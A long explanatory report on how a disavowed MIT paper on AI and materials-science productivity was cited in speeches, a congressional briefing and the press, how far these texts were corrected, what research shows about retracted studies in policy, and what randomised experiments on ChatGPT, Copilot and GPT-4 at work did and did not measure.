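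Lagarde said that early studies had suggested AI would raise the productivity of lower-skilled workers most, and cited the study of customer-support agents. She then said that in newer studies of more complex tasks (scientific research, running a business and investing), high performers gained disproportionately and some less productive workers did not improve. She concluded that labour-market inequality was likely to increase even if AI helped more workers than it replaced. She called for "massive complementary investments in skills" to prevent this.

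Each of her three examples has a footnote. Footnote 15, for scientific research, cites the materials-science paper. Footnote 16, for running a business, cites the Kenyan experiment that Planet Money had described. Footnote 17, for investing, cites a 2023 paper by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, *From Transcripts to Insights: Uncovering Corporate Risks Using Generative AI*.

Judging by its title, that paper is about using AI to identify the risks companies face. Investors would want to know about those risks, but nothing in the title suggests that the paper examines whether skilled investors gain more from AI than unskilled ones. Lagarde's staff may have meant to cite a different paper, or may have read something into this one that its title does not convey. It would be unwise to count the paper as support for her claim without finding that comparison in the text.

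The dates in the footnotes also weaken Lagarde's contrast between "early studies" and "newer studies". She dated the customer-support study to April 2023 and the papers on Kenya and corporate risks to the same year. Only the materials-science paper, from November 2024, was clearly newer. Without it, her footnotes show disagreement about who gains between two studies of very different kinds of work from the same year, rather than a change in the evidence over time.

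The Kenyan experiment supports part of what she said and goes further in one respect, since the weaker entrepreneurs did worse with AI instead of merely failing to improve. But those entrepreneurs chose what to ask. According to Planet Money, the low performers asked about particularly difficult problems and could not tell which advice would help them. An employee whose firm chooses the tool and sets the task may have far fewer chances to make these mistakes. Kenyan entrepreneurs are in a very different position from employees across Europe, and the supposed experiment in a large company's laboratory had made it seem safer to generalize from one group to the other.

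Lagarde's prediction could still be right, because AI could widen inequality in other ways, such as by replacing some jobs outright. But she based it on three papers. One has been disavowed, another appears to be about something else, and the third concerns people who are not employees.

Planet Money had also paired the materials-science paper with the Kenyan experiment, in January. Few studies at the time suggested that AI favours strong performers, so anyone looking for such evidence would probably have found the same two, and Lagarde's staff need not have taken the idea from the newsletter. The shortage also helps explain why one bad paper could matter so much. It supplied a large part of the evidence for its conclusion, whereas a fabricated study of whether AI speeds up routine writing would have been one among many.

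### Did it change any decisions?

The official texts give little support to Acemoglu and Autor's worry that the paper was affecting projections. Neither Barr nor Lagarde quoted any of its numbers. The Congressional Research Service printed the 44 percent figure, but Handwerker did not use it in a forecast.

These texts also do not show that the paper changed a decision. Barr announced no new rule and said the views were his own. Handwerker made no recommendation. Lagarde called for spending on skills, but she did so in a welcome address at a conference, and the ECB does not set Europe's training budgets.

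To show an effect on policy, a researcher would need other evidence, such as successive drafts of a speech, notes from a committee that had used the briefing, or an official's recollection. They would also have to work out what the official would have done otherwise. Lagarde would quite possibly have recommended more training whatever the studies' results, because people who expect technology to change jobs commonly recommend it. In that case, the paper affected the reasons she gave but not the policy she favoured.

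Looking for such effects would also require a more complete list of the texts that used the paper. Stanford University's page on the case omits Barr's speech, which mentions the paper only in one of more than thirty footnotes. Other uses could be just as easy to miss.

### Corrections, and texts without them

After MIT's statement of 16 May 2025, anyone who had used the paper could add a note, remove the passage, publish something new or do nothing. The table shows how much each of eight texts depended on the study and what happened to it.

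| Text | Date in 2025 | Role of the study | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet Money | 7 January | One of two studies suggesting that AI widens inequality | No note on one member station's copy in August 2026 |
| The Atlantic | 14 January | Subject of the episode | Editor's note in the description |
| Freakonomics Radio | Early 2025 | Passing example | Show notes in one directory still listed the paper in June 2026 |
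| Wladawsky-Berger | February | Subject of the post | Postscript above the original text |
| Barr | 18 February | One of four sources for a speculative sentence | No note by December 2025 |
| Congressional Research Service | 27 March | One of three case studies | Case study removed and note added |
| Lagarde | 1 April | One of three sources for a prediction | No note by July 2026 |
| Quanta Magazine | 30 April | Basis of one section | Notes and asterisks added, original text kept |

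The Congressional Research Service dated its revised briefing 16 May, the same day as MIT's statement, although the file is time-stamped 20 May and may not have reached readers until then. The revision dropped the section on materials scientists, leaving two of Handwerker's three case studies. A note at the end explained that an earlier version had summarised the paper, and quoted the advice that nobody should rely on its findings. The note attributed this advice to MIT's economics department, but the words were Acemoglu's and Autor's. Adding the note was much better than quietly deleting the section, because someone who remembered the March version could find out why the section was gone.

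But the correction left one conclusion without the reason originally given for it. In the revised briefing, the findings still "highlight how much is still unknown" about which workers AI will affect most. In March, that sentence referred to the disagreement between studies, but the two studies that remained both found that less experienced workers gained most. The sentence is still true, because two studies cannot cover every occupation. An editor who searches a document for a paper's title can easily overlook a conclusion that depends on the paper without naming it. The March version also remains available on EveryCRSReport, a website that collects the service's publications.

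Quanta Magazine kept its article intact but put an asterisk at each of six places that drew on the study, and added a note at the top and another, dated 19 May, at the bottom. The asterisks mark Romero's and Listgarten's reactions as well as the numbers, so readers can see which parts of the argument to set aside. This handles conclusions that depended on the study better than the congressional briefing did. But the false account remains in full view, and someone who copies a paragraph may leave out the asterisk. MIT had begun its confidential review before the article appeared, although Quanta wrote in the bottom note that MIT "uncovered fatal problems" afterward.

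According to The Atlantic's note, but not MIT's statement, arXiv had cited incomplete institutional review board (ethics board) requirements as well as doubts about the data. This appears to conflict with the ethics approval number on the paper's first page. In October 2025, another podcast directory still listed The Atlantic's episode without the note and with its original summary, in which a new study "shows the technology's profound impact on scientific productivity".

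On the day of MIT's announcement, The Wall Street Journal reported that MIT no longer stood behind the paper and acknowledged its own earlier coverage of the research, as quoted in Slashdot's *MIT Says It No Longer Stands Behind Student's AI Research Paper*. Lahart, who had reported the December story, later helped reconstruct how the student had misled people. The Economist, which had also cited the paper, ran an article on the student's downfall on 22 May. Follow-up articles like these can explain far more than a two-line note, but a reader who finds the original story through a search may never see them.

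Changing the text of a published speech would make it a less accurate record of what the official said that day. A dated note could instead be added below Barr's or Lagarde's footnote, so that the next speechwriter knows not to reuse the source. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, republished Lagarde's speech on 7 April 2025, so that copy would need a note as well as the one on the ECB's website.

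arXiv's withdrawal notice does not solve this problem either. Barr's footnote and the March briefing both linked to a copy of the paper on the student's personal website, where arXiv had no power to add a warning. Lagarde's footnote gave only the title and date. A reader who followed Barr's link would have bypassed the page on which arXiv had marked the paper as withdrawn.

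## What citation studies and other retractions show

Four of the eight texts in the table above carry some kind of correction. Whether that is a good record depends on what usually happens after a retraction. Researchers have studied this a fair amount, nearly always in medicine.

### Retracted research in policy documents

Malkov, Yaqub and Siepel (2023), in *The Spread of Retracted Research into Policy Literature*, used three databases to find policy documents that cite retracted papers, sorted the citations by type, and interviewed some of the documents' authors. They found that 2.3 percent of retracted papers had been cited in policy documents. This is different from the share of policy documents that cite a retracted paper.

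Malkov and colleagues considered the figure higher than might be expected, and close to some benchmarks for unretracted research. Other benchmarks are much lower. Murat's *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* mentions a count of nearly 11.3 million papers published between 2000 and 2014, of which only 0.32 percent had a policy citation in the Altmetric database. A database that collects more policy documents will find more citations, and retracted papers tend to have been prominent, so the figure does not show that officials prefer bad research. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) reports that retracted papers in biomedicine drew about 1.3 times as many citations as comparable papers even before their retraction.

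Malkov and colleagues found that policy documents cited retracted research positively twice as often as negatively, and that the positive citations often came after the retraction. The documents were also more likely to cite retracted work that contained errors than work retracted for other reasons. (A journal may retract a sound paper because it had already been published elsewhere.) Some types of policy organisation seemed better than others at spotting problematic research.

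Politicians in the United States and Britain used Reinhart and Rogoff's paper "Growth in a Time of Debt" to argue for austerity, and in 2013 economists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst disputed its main finding. Social Science Space's *the risks of using research based evidence in policymaking* (2023) reported that Overton had recorded 320 citations of the paper in policy documents from 23 countries, and that new ones were still appearing. The article wrongly described the paper as retracted, when its error had only been corrected. The total includes documents from before 2013 and any that cite the paper to criticise it, so it is a better measure of the paper's fame than of how many officials were misled.

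### How policy-citation databases work

Companies such as Overton and Altmetric collect documents from the websites of governments, international bodies and think tanks. Their software extracts the text, looks for references and matches them to records of scholarly papers. A DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give an article, is the easiest to match. Researchers using the results then have to merge editions and translations, or one report in six languages may count as six.

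Iwaniec-Thompson, Sormanen and Thelwall (2026), in *We do the best we can with the information we have*, used Altmetric to trace news stories about retracted papers. They list the usual complaints that Altmetric favours English-language sources, defines news media very broadly and contains dead links. Of the 100 news stories they selected for close reading, 22 were no longer available.

Toner-Rodgers's paper would have been hard to trace in this way. A search for DOIs alone would probably have missed all three official texts that cited it, though matching titles as well might have found them. Preprints are generally hard to trace because the same paper can appear on a personal page, a server and in a working-paper series, sometimes under different titles. Overton does pick up some economics working papers, as its COVID-19 figures showed.

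A database includes a speech only if someone posts the text on a website it collects from, and the software can match the speech to a study only if the text contains a reference. If a minister says that AI makes scientists 44 percent more productive without naming a source, the software can't trace the claim. If an official takes the number from a think tank's summary, the citation goes to the think tank rather than the study.

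A study that starts from a list of journal retractions would miss the materials-science paper for another reason, since no journal ever retracted it. This problem is particularly bad in economics. Cox, Craig and Tourish (2018), in *Retraction statements and research malpractice in economics*, analysed just 55 retracted articles from 734 economics journals and complained that the notices were often vague. Mohasel Arjomandi counted 62,735 retracted papers across all fields in the October 2026 copy of the Retraction Watch database. The later date explains some of the gap, because journals now retract far more papers. Economists may make fewer serious errors than biologists, but it is hard to believe they make so few. Policy-citation studies therefore probably underestimate, by an unknown amount, how often officials rely on discredited economics.

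### How often researchers cite papers after retraction

Retraction reduces citations. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 biomedical papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with other papers from the same journals and years. The retracted papers received 0.66 times as many citations as the comparison papers in the first year after retraction and 0.47 times as many in the second, though they still received about two citations each that year.

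*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* covered 792 retracted articles that other papers had cited. Researchers cited 78 percent of them at least once after retraction, and cited 30 percent of them more often after retraction than before. The study's conclusion was that retraction was not associated with fewer citations. But citations accumulate over time, and a quickly retracted paper has little time to collect them beforehand. An earlier study, which Hsiao and Schneider (2021) describe in *Continued use of retracted papers*, compared equal periods before and after retraction for 250 papers, and citations fell for 240 of them.

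The citations that remain after retraction are spread very unevenly across papers. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 papers at random from those retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 in OpenAlex, a free index of research. Later work had cited 53 percent of these a year or more after retraction. The median paper had one such citation, while a single paper had 637 of the 2,210 total. The one-year gap matters because someone who cites a paper the month after its retraction may have submitted their own manuscript long before.

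The number of articles that cite retracted work has grown quickly. In *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, Cabanac and Weber-Boer searched 12.2 million articles for references to papers that were already retracted. They found 674 articles with such references in 2005 and 13,927 in 2024, a rise from 0.18 percent to about 1.4 percent of all biomedical articles. (The abstract gives 1.69 percent for 2024, which does not follow from its own counts.) Part of the increase is because journals now retract far more papers, so there are more to cite.

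Cabanac also built the "Feet of Clay" detector, which searches reference lists for retracted papers. Cabanac (2025) reported in *Problematic Paper Screener* that by January 2025 it had found more than 764,000 articles that cite retracted work, about 5,000 of them with at least five retracted references. Cabanac and Weber-Boer found about 110,000 biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, so the 764,000 very likely include many that cited the work before it was retracted. Those earlier citations were not careless, but the conclusions of the articles that made them may still need another look.

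A retracted reference is weak evidence that the article citing it is also bad. Mohasel Arjomandi took 10.5 million biomedical papers and the retractions known in January 2024, then checked which of the papers journals retracted over the next 33 months. About 3 in 1,000 of the papers that cited a retracted paper were later retracted, compared with 0.35 in 1,000 of the rest. Among papers from the same journal and year, the odds of retraction were about three times as high for those that cited a retracted paper. But 84 percent of the papers later retracted had no retracted references.

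Authors seldom tell readers that a paper they cite has been retracted. Mohasel Arjomandi cites Hsiao and Schneider's finding that only 5.4 percent of passages citing biomedical papers after their retraction mention the retraction. Authors mention it much more often when the retracted paper is famous. For Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism, *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 56 percent of 881 citing works noted the partial or full retraction. By 2018 the figure was 54 of 61. The materials-science paper is closer to Wakefield's, because the newspaper that made it famous also reported its collapse. Half of the texts carry a correction, which is probably a far higher share than for a less notorious study.

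Citing a bad study does not always lead to a wrong conclusion. *What difference might retractions make?* examined 229 citations of retracted studies in meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies into one estimate. In 68 percent of cases, the retraction was at least a year old when the meta-analysis came out. But removing the retracted study changed the pooled estimate only slightly, because one bad study makes little difference among dozens. Lagarde and Handwerker each relied on three studies, so one bad study could affect their conclusions more.

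### Why the citations continue

One explanation is that writers copy references without opening the papers. This is hard to establish because a copied reference looks the same as a reference to a paper the writer has read. Citations of retracted papers may provide some evidence, and Woo and Walsh (2024), in *On the shoulders of fallen giants*, ask what they reveal about how people cite. A writer who cites a paper approvingly years after its retraction may never have opened it, or may have read an old copy with no retraction notice.

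Citations of nonexistent research are plainer evidence that official writers do not open everything they cite. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, describes such citations in official documents from 2025 and 2026. By one count, a report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency had 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492. South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy after journalists reported problems with at least six of its 67 academic citations. Drafters who do not notice that a cited paper does not exist are also unlikely to notice a retraction.

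Stored copies are another reason retracted papers continue to be cited. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist, studied a retracted paper in respiratory medicine whose citations rose substantially after the retraction. She told Lab Manager, a magazine for laboratory managers, that a paper's retraction status spreads more slowly than the PDF. She also thought it mattered that the paper claimed to be the first randomised trial on a question with little earlier research. The materials-science paper appealed to readers for much the same reason.

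Retractions are often recorded, but not everywhere the papers appear. OpenAlex correctly marked 392 of the 397 papers in Gracia's sample as retracted. Gracia also searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used to train language models, and estimated that it contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79 percent of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. An AI model did nearly all the reading for this study, and several of the study's controls failed, so these numbers are more reliable as approximations than as exact figures.

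Someone who asks a chatbot about a retracted paper may get no warning. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns*, Thelwall (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, to judge the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Labels seem to help, at least with legal texts. When Gracia showed five models an original and a corrected passage of EU law, the models chose the corrected one 53 percent of the time. When Gracia added dates and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99 percent of the time.

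Errors also spread through secondary citation, when a writer cites another writer's account of a study. *Scientific Misinterpretation and Information Laundering in U.S. Policy*, a conference paper from August 2026, used a language model to compare American policy documents with the research they cite. It found that think tanks were nearly twice as likely as governments or intergovernmental organisations to misinterpret the science, usually in favour of their own policy positions, and that government documents were more likely to cite these misinterpretations afterwards. It also reports that the current Trump administration has stopped citing think tanks and now distorts science about as much as they do. Retracting the original study would not correct these errors, because they lie in how it was reported.

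The press usually gives a finding more attention than its correction. Iwaniec-Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found updates on only 8 percent of news articles about COVID-19 papers that journals later retracted. They also interviewed ten journalists in Britain and ten in Finland, none of whom monitored retractions systematically. The journalists lacked time, nobody paid them to recheck old stories, and they mostly heard of retractions by luck or through informal contacts.

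Publications can fix this if they want to. In September 2026, the psychology news site PsyPost (2026) announced a program that checks its archive daily against Retraction Watch and Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. Such a check works best for journal articles and might have missed MIT's disavowal.

### The meta-analysis on ChatGPT and learning

The most widely read retracted study of generative AI so far concerns learning rather than productivity. On 6 May 2025 *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal, published a meta-analysis by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University. They pooled 51 studies from November 2022 to February 2025 and concluded that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on students' performance and moderate effects on higher-order thinking and on how students perceived their learning.

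The reported effect on performance was g = 0.867, where g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average student with ChatGPT did better than about 81 percent of the students without it, an effect few educational interventions achieve.

Ben Williamson, a digital education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, told 404 Media for *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* that readers had accessed the paper almost 400,000 times within a month and that influential people had shared it as evidence for promoting AI in schools. By the time of the retraction, it had nearly half a million readers and more than 500 citations, 262 of them in Springer Nature's own peer-reviewed journals, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT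 boosts learning*.

Less than a month after Wang and Fan's study appeared, Williamson called it flawed and overhyped in a blog post. Soon afterwards Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway posted a preprint, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*. They said Wang and Fan had made many errors in extracting data from the original studies and were inconsistent in what they reported. Ingebrigtsen and Lukic had corresponded with Wang and Fan for two weeks without resolving the problems, so they asked the editors to consider a retraction.

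Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) describes their objections in more detail. Wang and Fan had given inconsistent counts of the studies they included and had not weighted the studies properly. One of the studies was itself retracted, and others were mislabelled, very small or implausibly positive. The paper's forest plot, a chart of each study's result beside the pooled one, implied an effect closer to 0.5. On the same bell curve, that would put the average ChatGPT user ahead of 69 percent of the comparison group instead of 81 percent. Readers could have noticed this in the published paper, much as they could have checked the significance stars in Toner-Rodgers's tables.

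Correcting the arithmetic would not have made the result reliable. Ilkka Tuomi, another critic, argued that the original studies were too different from each other for an average to be meaningful, and that some came from low-quality and possibly predatory journals. He also noticed that Wang and Fan had used the same search terms as an earlier meta-analysis, including its spelling mistakes. Both Tuomi and Williamson doubted that researchers could have completed dozens of good studies so soon after ChatGPT's release. The timing is a reason for suspicion, but classroom experiments can be short, so a quick study isn't necessarily a bad one.

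The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publishing it. According to the notice, "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and its conclusions, and Wang and Fan had not replied to correspondence about the retraction. The notice did not allege misconduct. Most of the 500 citations must have come before the retraction, so the people who made them could not have known of it, but they missed or chose not to mention public criticism that was already months old.

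Plagiarism Today wrote that the paper had probably shaped AI policy, but did not name a policy. There is better evidence that the research the paper drew on was weak. In *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, published on Code Acts in Education, Williamson describes a review by František Bartoš and others of almost 70 meta-analyses on AI and learning. Most of the meta-analyses reported benefits, but the review found severe publication bias and results that varied enormously between studies. Bartoš and his co-authors still considered it plausible that AI helps students learn, and the retraction is not evidence against that. Even if the paper's result had been sound, it would not have shown that anyone produces more per hour at work.

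### The survey on AI and confidence at work

In April 2026 *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, a journal of the American Psychological Association (APA), published a paper by Sarah Baldeo, who runs a consulting firm that sells AI services. She reported that 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada had completed work-like tasks using AI, and she examined how much they relied on it and how confident they felt. The APA issued a press release, and *Time* and Futurism covered the study.

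Sandra Grinschgl, a psychologist at the University of Bern, noticed that the bars in one chart did not match the numbers printed on them. She and two colleagues, Ian Hussey and Malte Elson, then assessed the paper using a checklist for judging a study's trustworthiness. Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* reports that they concluded the results "appear to be mathematically impossible". They also knew of no online research platform that could record people's exchanges with AI as Baldeo described. About 600 of her participants were supposedly executives or senior leaders, who rarely have time for surveys. The paper's title referred to executive function and cognitive harm, but she had measured neither. Other readers found that it cited a paper that did not exist.

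Baldeo answered some of these criticisms. She blamed the chart on a rendering error, supplied another paper as the correct reference, and gave the journal proof that a Canadian ethics board had approved the study. The editor accepted that the missing ethics statement was partly the journal's oversight. Baldeo claimed on LinkedIn to have brain scans for a third of the participants, then said that the participants had provided the scans themselves, and finally said that the scans were unrelated to the article.

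The journal asked the author for her data, and she refused to share them. By mid-September it had retracted the paper, Retraction Watch reported in *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026). Her refusal does not prove that the survey never took place, but the editors did not have to settle that question. A journal can retract a paper because its author will not let anyone check it, whereas no editor has that power over a working paper.

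## Randomised experiments on set tasks

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, reports an experiment on ChatGPT and office writing. *Science* published it in July 2023, and it is among the most cited experiments in the field, along with one on programmers and one on management consultants. Barr cited all three in a single footnote. Noy and Zhang shared their data, so anyone can download the files and rerun the analysis. The researcher behind the survey on AI and confidence would not share the data.

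Each works much like the invented trial of 100 clerks, except that the researchers choose the work.

### Office writing with ChatGPT

In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They included managers, marketers, grant writers and data analysts. Each wrote two short pieces suited to their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Everyone wrote the first without help. Before the second, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and the other half signed up for an unrelated document editor so that both groups were equally inconvenienced. Three experienced people from the same occupation graded each piece from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

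People without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes to write the second piece. Access to ChatGPT cut this by 11 minutes, or about 40 percent (95 percent interval roughly 8 to 14 minutes). Grades rose by 18 percent, or 0.41 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.59).

These are the effects of being offered ChatGPT. Of the people offered it, 80 percent used it for the task, as did 10 to 20 percent of the others. Dividing the 11 minutes by the difference in use between the two groups, as with the clerks, gives a saving of 16 to 18 minutes for those who used ChatGPT because of the offer.

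Most participants who used ChatGPT did little writing. A third handed in its first answer unchanged. About half edited it, but most of these spent two minutes or less after pasting in the text. Their grades were no better than those for unedited ChatGPT output, so the experiment mainly measured how well GPT-3.5 could write a short piece from a clear brief.

This also explains why the gap between strong and weak writers shrank. If most people hand in the same program's text, their own ability hardly affects the grade. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 in the group with ChatGPT. Barr's remark about weaker workers catching up rested partly on this paper, but the weaker writers had mostly handed in ChatGPT's text instead of writing their own.

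Noy and Zhang registered the experiment in advance with the American Economic Association. They paid for it with an MIT fund, a US government fellowship and a grant from George Mason University's Mercatus Center, so none of the money came from a company that sells AI.

### A toy web server

The best-known number on AI and programming, a 55.8 percent reduction in completion time, comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and paid them between $20 and $160, depending on speed, to write a "toy" web server in JavaScript that passed twelve automatic tests. Forty-five of the programmers could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types, and 50 could not. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it.

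The 95 percent interval runs from 21 to 89 percent, so Copilot could be anything from a useful aid to a tool that does nearly all the work. Only 35 people in each group finished, so random assignment alone did not determine who was compared. If Copilot helped some slow programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, they raised the Copilot group's average time and made the estimate too low. The dropouts may also have differed in ways that bias it upwards. Peng and colleagues reported that less experienced programmers gained more, but the p-value for that result was 0.063.

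"55.8 percent faster" is also ambiguous. The time per server fell by 55.8 percent, from about 161 minutes to 71, so servers per hour rose by about 126 percent. Peng and colleagues called the result a 55.8 percent increase in productivity when they considered what it might mean for the American economy. This error understates their finding, but it matters less than their extrapolation from one toy server to the work of 4.6 million people in computing and mathematical jobs.

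Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot and presumably paid for the study. The experiment ended just before Copilot went on general release. The paper does not mention preregistration. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) notes that GitHub's result drew a lot of attention and served as marketing, but that no peer-reviewed venue has published it.

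### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run with Boston Consulting Group (BCG) on 758 of its consultants. They were randomly assigned to work without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training materials on how to use it. The working paper came out in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published the final version two and a half years later.

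About half of them, 385 people, were given an 18-step task of inventing a shoe for a neglected market and planning its launch. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of the steps and worked 25.1 percent faster. The average quality score without GPT-4 was 4.4 on a ten-point scale. GPT-4 alone raised it by 1.3 points, and GPT-4 with the training raised it by 1.5 points (standard errors 0.07 and 0.06), an average improvement of 32 percent.

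The size of the quality gain depends a lot on who grades the work. Business students gave the scores behind the 32 percent gain. When GPT-4 graded the answers, the gain was 17 to 19 percent. Design students who judged only the creativity of individual shoe ideas put it at 12 to 14 percent, and three of them who graded all 18 steps put it at 36 to 39 percent. Every set of graders preferred the work done with AI, so the direction of the effect is secure, but the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the grading scale.

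The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with staff contained details that changed the answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had tested the case beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would give the wrong answer if a consultant simply pasted in the material. Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants recommended the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6 percent did, and with GPT-4 and training only 60 percent did. The intervals for these two drops, both measured against the group without AI, are about 4 to 24 and 14 to 35 percentage points.

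Consultants with AI also finished this task faster, and graders found their recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when wrong. A manager who skimmed the reports might therefore have preferred the worse advice.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between tasks GPT-4 does well and tasks it does badly a "jagged frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Their experiment shows that the same tool can help and harm the same kind of worker. But they chose the shoe tasks because GPT-4 did well on them and the brand case because it did badly, so neither the gain nor the loss is an average for consulting. A single brand case also cannot show how often the harm occurs.

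Harvard Business School paid for the study. BCG staff designed the tasks, the company collected the data, and three of the nine authors worked there. The researchers registered the design and main analyses in advance, but the registration did not include the idea of a frontier or describe the tasks in detail.

### What a set task leaves out

Randomised experiments on set tasks provide about the best possible evidence of AI's effect on those tasks. Everyone in a group gets the same brief and the same time limit, and graders don't know who had help. Experiments on people's own work are less controlled because the jobs differ from person to person and from week to week.

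A drawback of these experiments is that the researchers choose the work. Noy and Zhang acknowledged that clear, generic writing was arguably what ChatGPT did best. Their participants rated its usefulness at 4.4 out of 5 for the set task, but two weeks later those using it in their jobs rated it 3.66. About a third of those not using it at work said it was no use to them, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or company.

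These experiments also leave out checking, which took up a third of the time the clerks saved. Noy and Zhang chose tasks that did not depend on exact facts, partly because checking every assertion would have used up their budget for graders. *AI and jobs* (2025) reviews controlled experiments and finds that generative AI usually speeds up writing and coding but does not reliably improve quality.

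Rework takes longer to appear, and Borg and colleagues ran one of the few experiments designed to look for it. In late 2024 they had developers add a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. They then randomly assigned the resulting code to other developers, who extended it without AI. Nearly all of the 151 participants were professionals. The second group took about as long to extend code written with AI as code written without it, and the quality of their own code did not differ significantly either. This is reassuring, at least for small applications and the assistants of 2024.

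A grader who marks one text at a time can't penalise it for resembling the others. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) reanalysed the company-wide emails that managers and human-resources staff wrote in Noy and Zhang's experiment, and identified 128 effects of ChatGPT on the text. The results fit other evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike. That similarity wouldn't make a single email worse, but it could be a problem for a company that sells advertising.

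Participants in these experiments work alone and hand in the result, so their work doesn't have to wait for a supervisor, as the clerks' letters might. They also don't have to find a buyer for the extra work. Noy and Zhang thought demand for programming might grow greatly if it became cheaper, but they were less sure about advertising.

An hour-long experiment also can't measure what people learn, or fail to learn, over months. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers use an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the programmers as 52 mostly junior engineers. According to The Decoder, those with AI took about 23 minutes and those without took 25, which is not a significant difference, but on a quiz afterwards the AI group scored around 50 percent and the other group 65. Without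 the quiz, the experiment would have found only that AI made little difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that other controlled studies have found the same pattern, in which people do better work with AI but their unaided ability is later flat or weaker. It also says that nobody has shown this happening at scale.

### How a finding lost its conditions

All these limits were in the papers, often in plain words. Noy and Zhang wrote that their tasks "did not require context-specific knowledge or precise factual accuracy." In his speech of 18 February 2025, Barr said that in customer service, professional writing and software engineering, "GenAI-powered tools are already supporting workers, improving accuracy and speed". For writing, his footnote cites Noy and Zhang, along with a paper on graduate students.

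The experiment supports the claim about speed but not the one about accuracy. Graders gave the pieces written with ChatGPT higher marks for writing, content and originality, but a false statement could have earned full marks if it read well. A listener would also take "already supporting workers" to mean people doing their jobs, but the main result comes from paid volunteers on a website.

The same footnote cites Peng and colleagues, who wrote that their study "does not examine the effects of AI on code quality". It also cites the consulting experiment, but only for "worker gains". Of the three studies, only the consulting experiment scored answers as right or wrong, and accuracy fell on the task it scored that way. The footnote lists four other papers, one of which may better support the word. Barr could have avoided the problem by saying that people in experiments finished short writing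 and coding tasks faster with AI, and that graders preferred the writing done with AI.

A finding's condition can be stated briefly. The MIT Department of Economics headline *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* does so in its last four words. Authors with a product to discuss can be less careful. In June 2023, *Sea Change in Software Development* said that generative AI was already having a "dramatic impact on software development", and described the toy server a few lines later.

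People can also keep citing a figure from an early version of a paper after the published version has changed it. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites the 2023 working paper on consultants for work "rated over 40 percent higher in quality". The average in the published version is 32 percent. Anyone who cited the earlier figure copied it correctly, but would have to notice the change to update it.

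### Newer tools and newer experiments

The tools in the three experiments are now out of date. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best score by any model on a fixed set of workplace tasks rose from 31.3 percent in early 2023 (GPT-3.5) to 97.7 percent in mid-2026 (Claude Fable 5). The brand case that GPT-4 failed may well be easy for a current model, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues expected new models to handle tasks that earlier ones could not. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the well-known productivity studies tested code completion or chat, whereas programmers now delegate whole tasks to agents.

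However, newer tools have not produced steadily larger estimates. *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that every later extension to a broader population produced a smaller estimate than GitHub's. In a trial at Google, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) found that developers completed a realistic company task about 21 percent faster with AI. Borg and colleagues add that this result was not statistically significant after allowing for developers' proficiency and familiarity with the task. Harder tasks and more experienced participants probably explain much of the difference from the result on GitHub's toy server task.

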